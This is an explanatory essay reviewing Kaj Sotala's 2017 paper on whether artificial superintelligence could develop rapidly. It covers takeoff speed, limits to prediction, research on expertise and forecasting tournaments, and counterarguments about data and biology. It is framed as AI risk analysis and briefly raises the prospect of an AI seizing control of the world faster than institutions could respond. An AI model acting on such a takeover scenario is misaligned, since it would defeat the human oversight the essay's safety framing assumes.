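# Kaj Sotala's "How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?"

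## The question the paper asks and the shape of its argument

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is a 2017 paper on how far artificial intelligence could surpass human ability, and how quickly. It appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* (volume 92, number 11), in a focus issue on 21st-century frontiers. Sotala wrote it at the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had sketched some possible routes to superintelligence in an earlier paper, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, written as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

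Two versions of Sotala's 2017 paper are freely available, an early draft from 2016 that predates peer review and the revised manuscript he resubmitted to the journal after review. The revised manuscript is more cautious than the draft about how quickly superintelligence could develop.

Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily, in time and resources, it could acquire superhuman capability. He answers that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The revised manuscript concludes that a fairly quick rise to significant real-world capability "cannot be ruled out".

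The answers affect how people should prepare. If an AI could seize control of the world before anyone had time to respond, safety work would need to be very different than if AI improved slowly for decades and levelled off near human ability.

### Superintelligence and takeoff

Sotala uses the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

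Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Sotala's paper is mostly about quality superintelligence. One of Bostrom's examples of differences in quality is that animals never reach human cognitive abilities, however intensively people train them. Sotala interprets this to mean that an animal has the same opportunity to observe as a person would, but cannot turn its observations into good predictions about what to do.

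Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, he defines a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These ranges leave out a takeoff of a few weeks. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that argues against Bostrom's view, explains that a fast takeoff worries people because no existing institution or technology would have time to limit the system's growth within days or hours.

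Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. He models the process with a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The higher the recalcitrance, the less a given amount of effort achieves. Bostrom expects the effort to grow once AI reaches human level, first because people will invest more, and later because the AI will do most of the work of improving itself. He uses "crossover" for the point where the AI starts to contribute more than people do. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort that goes into the next. The reading-group summary lays out this argument step by step and disputes it.

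Sotala asks what a mind would have to become better at to count as superintelligent, and whether anything would limit that improvement. He does not build on the equation.

### Intelligence as the ability to predict

That approach needs an account of intelligence that covers both people and machines. Sotala uses one from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at it by looking for what existing definitions had in common, and Sotala notes that they collected 70, from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers.

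Some of those definitions list particular skills. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that humans use these skills to achieve goals, so their own definition already covers them. It also covers minds that achieve goals by other means.

They then turn the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game or problem fits this scheme. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, zero or two may be a better guess, and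 an intelligent agent would notice this after enough rounds and switch.

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, then adds up the results.

- $\mu$ is a single environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
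- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment a weight of about one in a million.

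The environments have to be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

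The measure ranks agents by breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that tallies which actions have paid off would outrank it. AIXI, an idealised agent, scores highest because it always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, given everything it has seen and the prior weight of each environment. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

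The weighting is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. This matters little for Sotala's argument, because he describes the formula only briefly and then works with the verbal idea. His later argument doesn't depend on how much weight simple environments get relative to complicated ones.

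Sotala does need the definition's link to prediction. An agent that does not know its environment in advance can choose well only if it can predict what its actions will lead to, and if it needs a great many observations to learn this, it will lose rewards in the meantime. He therefore takes the definition to mean that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, to predict which of its actions will bring the most reward. His first question then becomes the more exact one of how much better than humans AI could become at using small amounts of sense data to learn which actions best serve its goals.

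Sotala also assumes that the same description fits human expertise in any given field, so that a good firefighter or chess player is someone who has learned to predict which action will work. The rest of the paper depends on this assumption, because it is why he can treat findings about people as evidence about AI. He turned to the psychology of experts because theoretical AI research at the time had no precise account of how a mind acquires such abilities.

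### The argument from limits to prediction

Two of the critics Sotala answers are Monica Anderson, who wrote a 2010 article for *h+ Magazine*, and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who discussed Bostrom's book in 2016. Both start from the idea that if intelligence is the ability to predict, then whatever limits prediction also limits intelligence. As Sotala summarises them, they argue that extra intelligence brings only limited benefit past a certain point, because the world is too unpredictable.

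Planning far ahead is hard partly because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that events can go three ways at every step. A planner looking ten steps ahead has about 59,000 paths to consider, and one looking twenty steps ahead has about 3.5 billion. The planner would need about 59,000 times as much computing power to look ten steps further.

A forecaster can escape this by using a simplified model, but simplification introduces errors that accumulate over the course of the forecast. Sotala's early draft quotes Lawrence at length on this. Beyond some horizon, Lawrence writes, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates."

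The other difficulty is that, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements, a point Sotala cites from a 2016 column by Frank Martela. Weather is the standard example. Sotala draws on Roberto Buizza of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to explain that forecasters have far too few observations to determine the full state of the atmosphere, and that any small error in their estimate of its initial state grows.

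An illustration with invented numbers shows how steep the cost is. Let the error in a forecast double every two days. If $e_0$ is the error in the starting measurement, the error after $t$ days is

$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/2}$$

Suppose a temperature forecast is useful as long as its error stays below 3.2 degrees. If a starting error of 0.1 degrees doubles every two days, it reaches 3.2 degrees after ten days, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Forecasting ten days further ahead adds five more doublings, so the starting error must be $2^5 = 32$ times smaller, or about 0.003 degrees. Another ten days requires another factor of 32, which makes the measurement 1,024 times as precise as the original. An AI with instruments a thousand times better than ours could therefore forecast about twenty days further ahead than we can.

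Sotala accepts that similar considerations apply to predicting human societies. If they do, even a superhuman intelligence might have only a modest advantage over people. In the early draft, Sotala attributed the limit on weather prediction to the number of available data points. The revised manuscript lists three limits on long-term prediction in general: uncertainty in the data, uncertainty in the model and the computing time available.

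He replies that none of this conflicts with a rapid rise of AI. A limit can exist without humans being near it. Suppose that in the weather example people managed only five-day forecasts from measurements good enough for ten. A better forecaster could then double their range using the same measurements. The existence of a limit also doesn't settle how long an AI would take to pass from below the human level to above it, since an AI could reach the limit quickly even if the limit is low.

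Sotala also agrees that no AI could make one plan that covers every contingency, but his argument does not need one, because experts do not work that way either. In most games, a strong player cannot calculate a win from the first move but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. Someone who keeps revising a plan needs each forecast to hold only until the next revision.

This reply only removes an objection. To show that humans are far from the limits of prediction and that AI could approach those limits quickly, Sotala still needs evidence about how minds become good at predicting.

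### The argument in outline

The case he builds runs as follows.

1. Human expertise rests on mental representations and simulation. A mental representation is a structure in the mind that tells an expert what a situation means, what to expect and what to do. Simulation is working through, in the head or in a computer, how a situation arose or how an action would turn out.
2. AI needs counterparts to both. No system can calculate every possibility, so it has to learn regularities in the world, and machine-learning systems already do this. Sotala calls what they learn "models", to keep them distinct from human mental representations.
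3. AI could improve on human simulation. With enough computing power it could track more causes at once than a person can hold in mind, follow several lines of inquiry in parallel, and correct its simulations when they turn out wrong.
4. AI could also improve on the way people acquire mental representations. It could find patterns that people miss and learn more from less data. Biology constrains the human brain in ways that need not constrain a machine, and Sotala sees no reason why the benefits of greater intelligence should run out just where human biology does.
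5. Learning need not wait on contact with the world. In many fields an AI could test its predictions against existing records, such as published chess games or online conversations. Physics would probably still require new experiments, but an AI could begin with the fields that are quickest to master.
6. A fast rise to superhuman capability therefore cannot be ruled out. How fast it would be depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware arrive.

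## Evidence from studies of experts and forecasters

Sotala's account of expertise begins with the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other professionals make decisions. Experienced people mostly recognise what to do, while novices tend to reason through their options one by one and often do badly because they don't know which details matter.

### How experts decide

Klein calls his account the recognition-primed decision model. As Sotala summarises it from Klein's 1999 book, it works like this.

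1. The expert sees a situation and recognises it as a familiar type, such as a typical garage fire.
2. Recognition tells the expert which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond.
3. Ideally, the expert then knows at once what to do, without comparing alternatives.
4. If the situation is unfamiliar, the expert may first have to simulate it.

One of Klein's cases is a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen. They sprayed water on the fire with little effect. The room was much hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and oddly quiet for such a hot fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor they had been standing on collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he had not suspected was there. He at first put his decision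 down to extrasensory perception, and explained what had seemed wrong about the fire only in a later interview.

He had recognised a kitchen fire, so he had expectations about water, heat and noise. All of them proved wrong, which was reason enough to leave even though he couldn't explain why. Given more time, he might have simulated backwards and worked out that the fire was under the floor. People can also simulate forwards. A firefighter planning a rescue may picture a harness attached at various points on the person's body, and reject any point where it would put dangerous force on the person. This also takes mental representations, because the firefighter has to know what to include in the picture and how it will behave.

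The story makes the model easy to grasp but is weak evidence for it. It is a single case, and the lieutenant reconstructed his reasons afterwards. People retell it because his hunch was right, so it can't show how often such hunches are wrong.

### When practice produces skill

Sotala takes his account of how people acquire mental representations largely from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. A novice tries something, sees what happens, and forms a rough prediction for the next attempt. Improvement requires feedback as well as repetition, because someone who can't tell how well they are doing may repeat the same mistakes indefinitely.

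Ericsson's main example was classical music. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, describe how a teacher sets a goal that the student cannot yet reach and an exercise for reaching it. The student holds the desired sound in mind, plays, hears the difference and tries again. Students therefore also use the mental representation to judge their own playing, and it becomes finer as they improve. Training of this general kind can have enormous effects. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, mention a college student who could repeat 7 random digits from memory before training and 79 after more than 200 hours.

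Some jobs give people little to learn from. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. The good performers included weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and accountants. The bad ones included clinical psychologists, court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts.

Sotala attributes the difference between weather forecasters and intelligence analysts mainly to feedback. Weather forecasters repeat the same task with the same criteria and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts may face a new kind of problem each time, their questions are often partly subjective, and in many cases they never learn the answer.

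Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgment, to determine when people should trust an expert's intuition. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions. The field must have high validity, meaning that observable cues are reliably linked to later events or to the results of actions. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity. Poker does too, even though chance decides many hands, because good play reliably improves the odds. Kahneman and Klein judged the validity of long-term political forecasts and predictions about individual stocks to be practically zero.

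Research on practice gives this some support. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, that measured how much people had practised and how well they performed. The average correlation was 0.35, so practice accounted for 12% (0.35 squared) of the differences in performance between people. This share depended on how predictable the activity was.

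| Predictability | Example | Correlation | Share explained by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Running | 0.49 | 24% |
| Moderate | Fencing | 0.35 | 12% |
| Low | Handling an aviation emergency | 0.21 | 4% |

The three researchers corrected their figures in a 2018 *Corrigendum*. Hambrick and colleagues report that, in the corrected figures, practice accounts for 14% of the differences overall. The share is 24% in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in professional work. The table's breakdown by predictability uses the original figures.

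Sotala cites the trend that practice contributes more in predictable activities, but not the size of the effect. Even in the most predictable activities, practice explained only about a quarter of the differences in performance. Ericsson and Harwell object that the analysis counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. When they kept only studies that met their stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier used some of the rejected studies to support his own view.

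Both sides accept that training improves people, but they disagree about how far it explains why some people end up better than others. Sotala's argument depends only on training improving people and on Kahneman and Klein's condition that a field must contain regularities to learn.

### The Good Judgment Project

By that condition, experts should show little skill at predicting world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a book published in 2005. Kahneman and Klein cited his results as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but they did not define "long-term". Sotala adds in a footnote that people can forecast political events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, and that accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years.

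Tetlock next studied shorter-range forecasts. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013.

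The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Over the two years they forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers until a question closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market. They also gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of training in probability or in imagining scenarios. After the first year they grouped the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of 12 superforecasters.

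The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the probability a forecaster gives to "yes", and let $o$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The score adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no":

$$B = (f-o)^2 + \big((1-f)-(1-o)\big)^2 = 2(f-o)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), this scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe.

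Sotala quotes a superforecaster who considered in November 2014 whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production with the other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The Saudis had large reserves and could tolerate low prices, but they needed money for social spending. They might also think that cuts would not raise prices. The forecaster concluded that it "feels no-ish, 80%", which meant a 20% chance that they would agree. The Saudis did not support cuts, so the forecast scored $2(0.2-0)^2 = 0.08$. If they had supported cuts, it would have scored 1.28.

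In general, a forecaster who gives probability $p$ to whatever actually happens earns $2(1-p)^2$. A score of 0.25 therefore matches a probability of about 65% on the true outcome every time. Real forecasters are sometimes on the wrong side, so it helps to imagine another person who always states a confidence of $p$ and is right exactly that often. This person's average score is

$$p \cdot 2(1-p)^2 + (1-p) \cdot 2p^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

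The table applies both formulas to the three scores that Sotala uses.

| Brier score | Same probability on the true outcome every time | Same confidence every time, and right that often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 57% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 85% |
| 0.07 | 81% | 96% |

These are only guides to the scale, since real forecasters vary their confidence and some of the tournament's questions had more than two possible answers.

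Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. He also reports that they were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The first-year scores and the 300-day comparison come from *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. For the 0.07, Sotala cites Mellers and colleagues, but he misreads their table, which gives second-year scores for questions open at least a month.

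| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The 0.07 is the score for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed, when much of the relevant news was already in, not a score for the end of the year. The same people scored 0.25 that year on forecasts made in a question's first week. The drop from 0.25 to 0.07 therefore does not show that superforecasters improved that much from one year to the next.

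Superforecasters' lead over everyone else is real, though. They were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last. This gives Sotala some support, because it fits the claim that superforecasters could see further ahead.

According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters also kept their lead two years in a row. If luck had put them in the top 2%, their scores should have slipped back towards the average in the second year. But they worked in elite teams from that year on, so their scores reflect their teammates' help as well as individual skill.

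### From forecasters to AI

Sotala thinks much of this skill lies in considering many possible causes and judging how much each matters. His main example is Bill Flack, a superforecaster who had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after so many years, and concluded that it could. Then he listed ways it might have got there. Israel or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to incriminate Israel. Each possibility raised the chance of a positive test. For each one, he asked what else would have to be true, such as Israel having access to polonium and being willing to take the risk.

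Sotala argues that an AI could follow the same procedure on a larger scale. He cites Klein's finding that people's simulations tend to be limited to about three causal factors and six steps, which Klein suspects is due to limited working memory. Computer models can already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables. An AI could also use explicit rules to combine the considerations that the superforecaster on the OPEC question combined intuitively, then inspect and correct those rules when a forecast failed.

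An AI could also follow several lines of inquiry at once. A person who stops to research polonium testing may lose sight of the larger question, whereas an AI could give each subquestion its own process and have a main process combine the results. Sotala illustrates this by adapting LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which groups of small programs compete over what the system attends to. In his version, every group that passes a threshold gets its own stream of attention, and the streams exchange information.

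Sotala argues that parallel work helps, citing evidence that teams beat individuals with similar training. He puts the gap at 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points at the end of the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 at the end of the second. The first range matches the last-week scores that Mellers and colleagues report for that year, but the second matches their first-week scores. In the last week of second-year questions the gap was 0.08 to 0.10, so teamwork helped rather more than Sotala says. He expects an AI to gain even more from parallel work, because human teammates each have to read much of the same material and can share it only as fast as they can write and read.

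The inference from superforecasters to AI is plausible, but the forecasting tournament did not test it. Sotala has no count of the factors superforecasters weighed, but he infers from their discussions that they considered many more than three. Elsewhere he argues that they probably did not consider vastly more than other forecasters, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions. He uses this point to answer the argument from limits to prediction. He reasons that if a few extra factors let people see three times as far ahead, better forecasts need not require exponentially more variables.

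Both inferences could be right if the first few extra factors help a great deal, but that would be little evidence of how much the thousandth factor helps. Alternatively, superforecasters may have considered the same factors as everyone else and weighed them better.

Other explanations for the project's success have more direct support. Sotala mentions that its best algorithms for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts, but that figure describes pooled forecasts, not individuals. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit recruitment, training and more engaging ways of working with an advantage of roughly 10% each, and better statistical pooling with a 35% gain over a simple average. Their pooling method included pushing the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which requires no new information about the world. Chang,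 Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

These methods weaken Sotala's reason for concluding that machines could forecast better than people, which is that machines could run larger simulations. They do not count against the conclusion itself, because an AI could use all of them too.

Klein describes a professor who used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to simulate Poland's move from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two and built no simulation. The professor's forecast was largely right, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution as a fourth variable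 next time. That would probably help, but a larger memory would not have helped the professor see in advance that he needed this variable.

Sotala is careful about his most striking claim, that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* editor, wrote in 2013 that someone in the project had told him superforecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. The intelligence community has neither confirmed nor denied this, and Tetlock has said he believes it. Even if it is true, it fits Shanteau's explanation as well as Sotala's, because the tournament gave forecasters clear questions, definite answers and regular scores, which analysts often lack.

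### Fields that become predictable

Larger simulations are of little use in a field with no regularities to put into them, but Sotala argues that how predictable a field is depends partly on who is making the predictions. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until people learned from meteorological theory which cues to use. A system that finds patterns people miss might make other fields more predictable too.

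Sotala's main candidate for something AI could predict better than humans do is the behaviour of individual people. In a 2015 study, Youyou and colleagues used people's Facebook "likes" to build personality profiles that were slightly more accurate than those made by their friends. Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that likes can also predict private traits such as sexual orientation. No expert would have guessed some of the links. For example, men who liked the page "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. Sotala notes that these systems used fairly little data and not much intelligence, and he expects better methods to get more out of the same data.

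These studies show that machines can find useful cues that people overlook, but they don't show that an unpredictable field has become predictable in Kahneman and Klein's sense, which concerns later events and the results of actions. A person's personality and orientation already exist when the system infers them, so inferring them is a different task from predicting what that person will do next year or how they will respond to an argument.

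Sotala became more guarded on this point. He included the possibility of AI "mastering domains which are currently too hard for humans" in the abstract of his early draft. He left that phrase out of the revised abstract but kept the argument for it in the text.

Some events may be impossible for any forecaster to predict. The writer Nassim Taleb argues that history is shaped by "black swans", rare events that nobody anticipates and that have enormous effects. Tetlock and Gardner concede that they have no evidence that superforecasters could foresee something like the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that people can still forecast what follows, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. The Good Judgment Project began ten years after the attacks, so their claim is about questions of that kind, not forecasts made at the time. Sotala concludes that an AI surprised by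 such an event could still predict its consequences better than anyone else. If so, it would have an advantage in revising its plans, at least over the year or so for which forecasters have shown real skill.

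## Evidence on how fast minds and machines can learn

An AI that keeps revising its plans has to learn from events as they happen. Sotala argues that machines could learn in much less time than people and from far fewer examples. He first discusses why some people learn faster than others.

### Fast learners

Before adolescence, child prodigies perform about as well as adult professionals, although they have had far less time to train. Sotala cites a 2013 article by Ruthsatz and colleagues, who trace prodigies' skills largely to high general intelligence, exceptional working memory and close attention to detail. But prodigies are rare, and researchers pick them out because they succeeded. To judge how much a good working memory contributes, one would also need to know how many children with equally good memories never become prodigies.

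Sotala finds a similar pattern among ordinary music students. In a 2001 study of children learning instruments, McPherson and Renwick noted that those who already played another instrument learned faster. They suggested that these children could read music automatically, freeing their working memory for the new instrument. Some children also made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece. Slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or not to remember them.

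Piano teachers work around students' limited working memory by having them practise each hand separately before combining the two. Sotala suggests that an AI with a large enough working memory could skip such steps and learn complicated skills all at once.

Sotala also explains why giving an AI a better working memory may not be simple. Someone who simulated a human brain could not enlarge its working memory by installing more memory chips. People with better working memories may just be better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If so, an AI would need better algorithms as well as more hardware. Sotala thinks theoretical research and in-house experiments could plausibly produce those algorithms, but the studies of children don't show how hard that research would be.

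Ericsson's work on practice seems to conflict with this evidence, since he held that training matters and talent hardly does. Sotala answers that Ericsson's findings apply only to fields with objective measures of performance and strong competition, where experts eventually rely on specialised mental representations instead of general intelligence. This is a fair reading of Ericsson, but it also limits Sotala's argument, because he takes several of his examples of efficient learning from music and chess, which are both fields of this kind.

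### Gains at the top of the human range

If extra intelligence stopped helping below the level of the most able people, there would be little reason to expect much from a machine more intelligent than they are. Sotala uses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth to test whether it does. The study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people identified between 1972 and 1997, many of whom, despite its name, are more talented verbally than mathematically. He takes the following figures from two of the study's publications, Wai and colleagues (2005) and Lubinski and Benbow (2006).

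| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

Differences in ability within the top 1% are clearly associated with differences in achievement. The patent figures also provide a rough check on whether the gains shrink as ability rises. If ability follows a bell curve, the average members of the three talented groups are about 2.4, 3.1 and 4.0 standard deviations above the population mean. The share with patents doubles from the first group to the second and grows by a factor of 2.5 from the second to the third, though the second gap in ability is slightly wider. These figures don't suggest that the benefit of higher ability shrinks.

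These figures record achievements rather than learning speed. Tenured posts are scarce and patents go only to whoever is first, so a small advantage in ability can produce a large difference in results. Talented children may also get better teaching and more encouragement. Everyone in the study was human, so the figures cannot show that gains continue beyond the human range or carry over to machines.

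### Limits that come from biology

To look beyond the human range, Sotala lists several constraints on human brains from a 2011 *Scientific American* article by Douglas Fox. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and brain cells use a lot of energy. Neurons signal slowly, and the channels that carry their signals are unreliable. As a brain gains neurons, wiring takes up a growing share of its volume.

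None of these constraints concerns how useful more intelligence would be, so Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits should run out at the level our biology allows. He adds that returns may have been diminishing all along but stayed large enough for evolution to keep favoring bigger brains. By this argument, humans are unlikely to be exactly at the limit, which could be slightly or far above us.

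Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that one of these constraints may apply to machines too. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of 10,000, yet the number of links separating one neuron from another stays at about 2.6, because neurons in larger brains have more connections. Hibbard reasons that if mammal brains are a good model for intelligence, an AI could not grow simply by adding artificial neurons, because the connections would multiply as well. Sotala's argument avoids assuming that brains are a good model.

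Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sets out an argument from the fossil record that large gains in ability did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

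Drawing on the same work, Sotala notes that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain size can respond quickly to natural selection, so if size were all that mattered, going from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence would probably have taken much less time. Better algorithms must therefore have helped. But the small difference in size also shows that steady gains in ability do not always need exponentially more hardware, and Sotala concludes that fairly limited improvements might make an AI far more intelligent.

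The strength of this evidence depends on how one measures the gap between the species. A fourfold increase is two doublings. If each doubling added one "step" of intelligence and humans were two steps above chimpanzees, the comparison would fit an exponential law. No accepted scale rules out a gap of two steps. Humans also learn from one another, so part of the difference between a modern adult and a chimpanzee is knowledge that earlier generations collected, which a larger brain alone would not provide.

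### The objection that knowledge takes time

Hibbard's main argument against a fast takeoff is that intelligence depends on knowledge, as Matt Mahoney had argued in 2008, and that gaining knowledge requires interaction with the world. He makes this argument in a few sentences and does not estimate how long the interaction would take. He also expects the first human-level AI to use enormous computing resources efficiently, because a wasteful system would not have been first. That leaves little room for a sudden jump in either resources or efficiency.

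Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out a similar argument in more detail, using Bayes' rule for how an ideal reasoner updates a belief:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ before seeing the data $D$, and $P(H \mid D)$ is its probability afterwards. $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is their overall probability. A reasoner can improve its predictions in four ways, and Benthall asks how far an AI could get with each by rewriting itself.

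- **Accuracy.** It can apply the rule more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data.
- **Data.** It can benefit from better data without any fixed limit, but it has to get them from outside itself.

Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% probability of being true, and a certain test result is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One such result raises the probability to 67%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. A reasoner cannot justifiably get from 67% to 80% without more evidence, however long it thinks about the first result.

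Benthall combines this with Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by recalcitrance. If effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But an AI might use up the easy sources of data first, so that recalcitrance rises with intelligence as well. Benthall's version is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

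where $I$ is intelligence, the top line is effort, the bottom line is recalcitrance, and the other symbols are positive constants. As $I$ becomes large, the growth rate settles at $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. The system keeps improving, but by the same amount each year.

This result depends on recalcitrance rising in proportion to intelligence. If it rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would still accelerate. Benthall does not claim to know the true relationship and says the argument is not decisive. The argument from limits on accuracy and speed has the same weakness that Sotala found in the argument from limits to prediction, since a limit matters only to a system close to it. The point about data is stronger, because self-improvement cannot replace evidence that nobody has collected.

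### Learning from records

Sotala accepts that expertise requires feedback, but argues that the feedback need not come from live interaction. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and if they were wrong, go back to see what they missed. People can keep up such effortful study only for limited periods, but an AI with enough computing power could study everything it observes this way.

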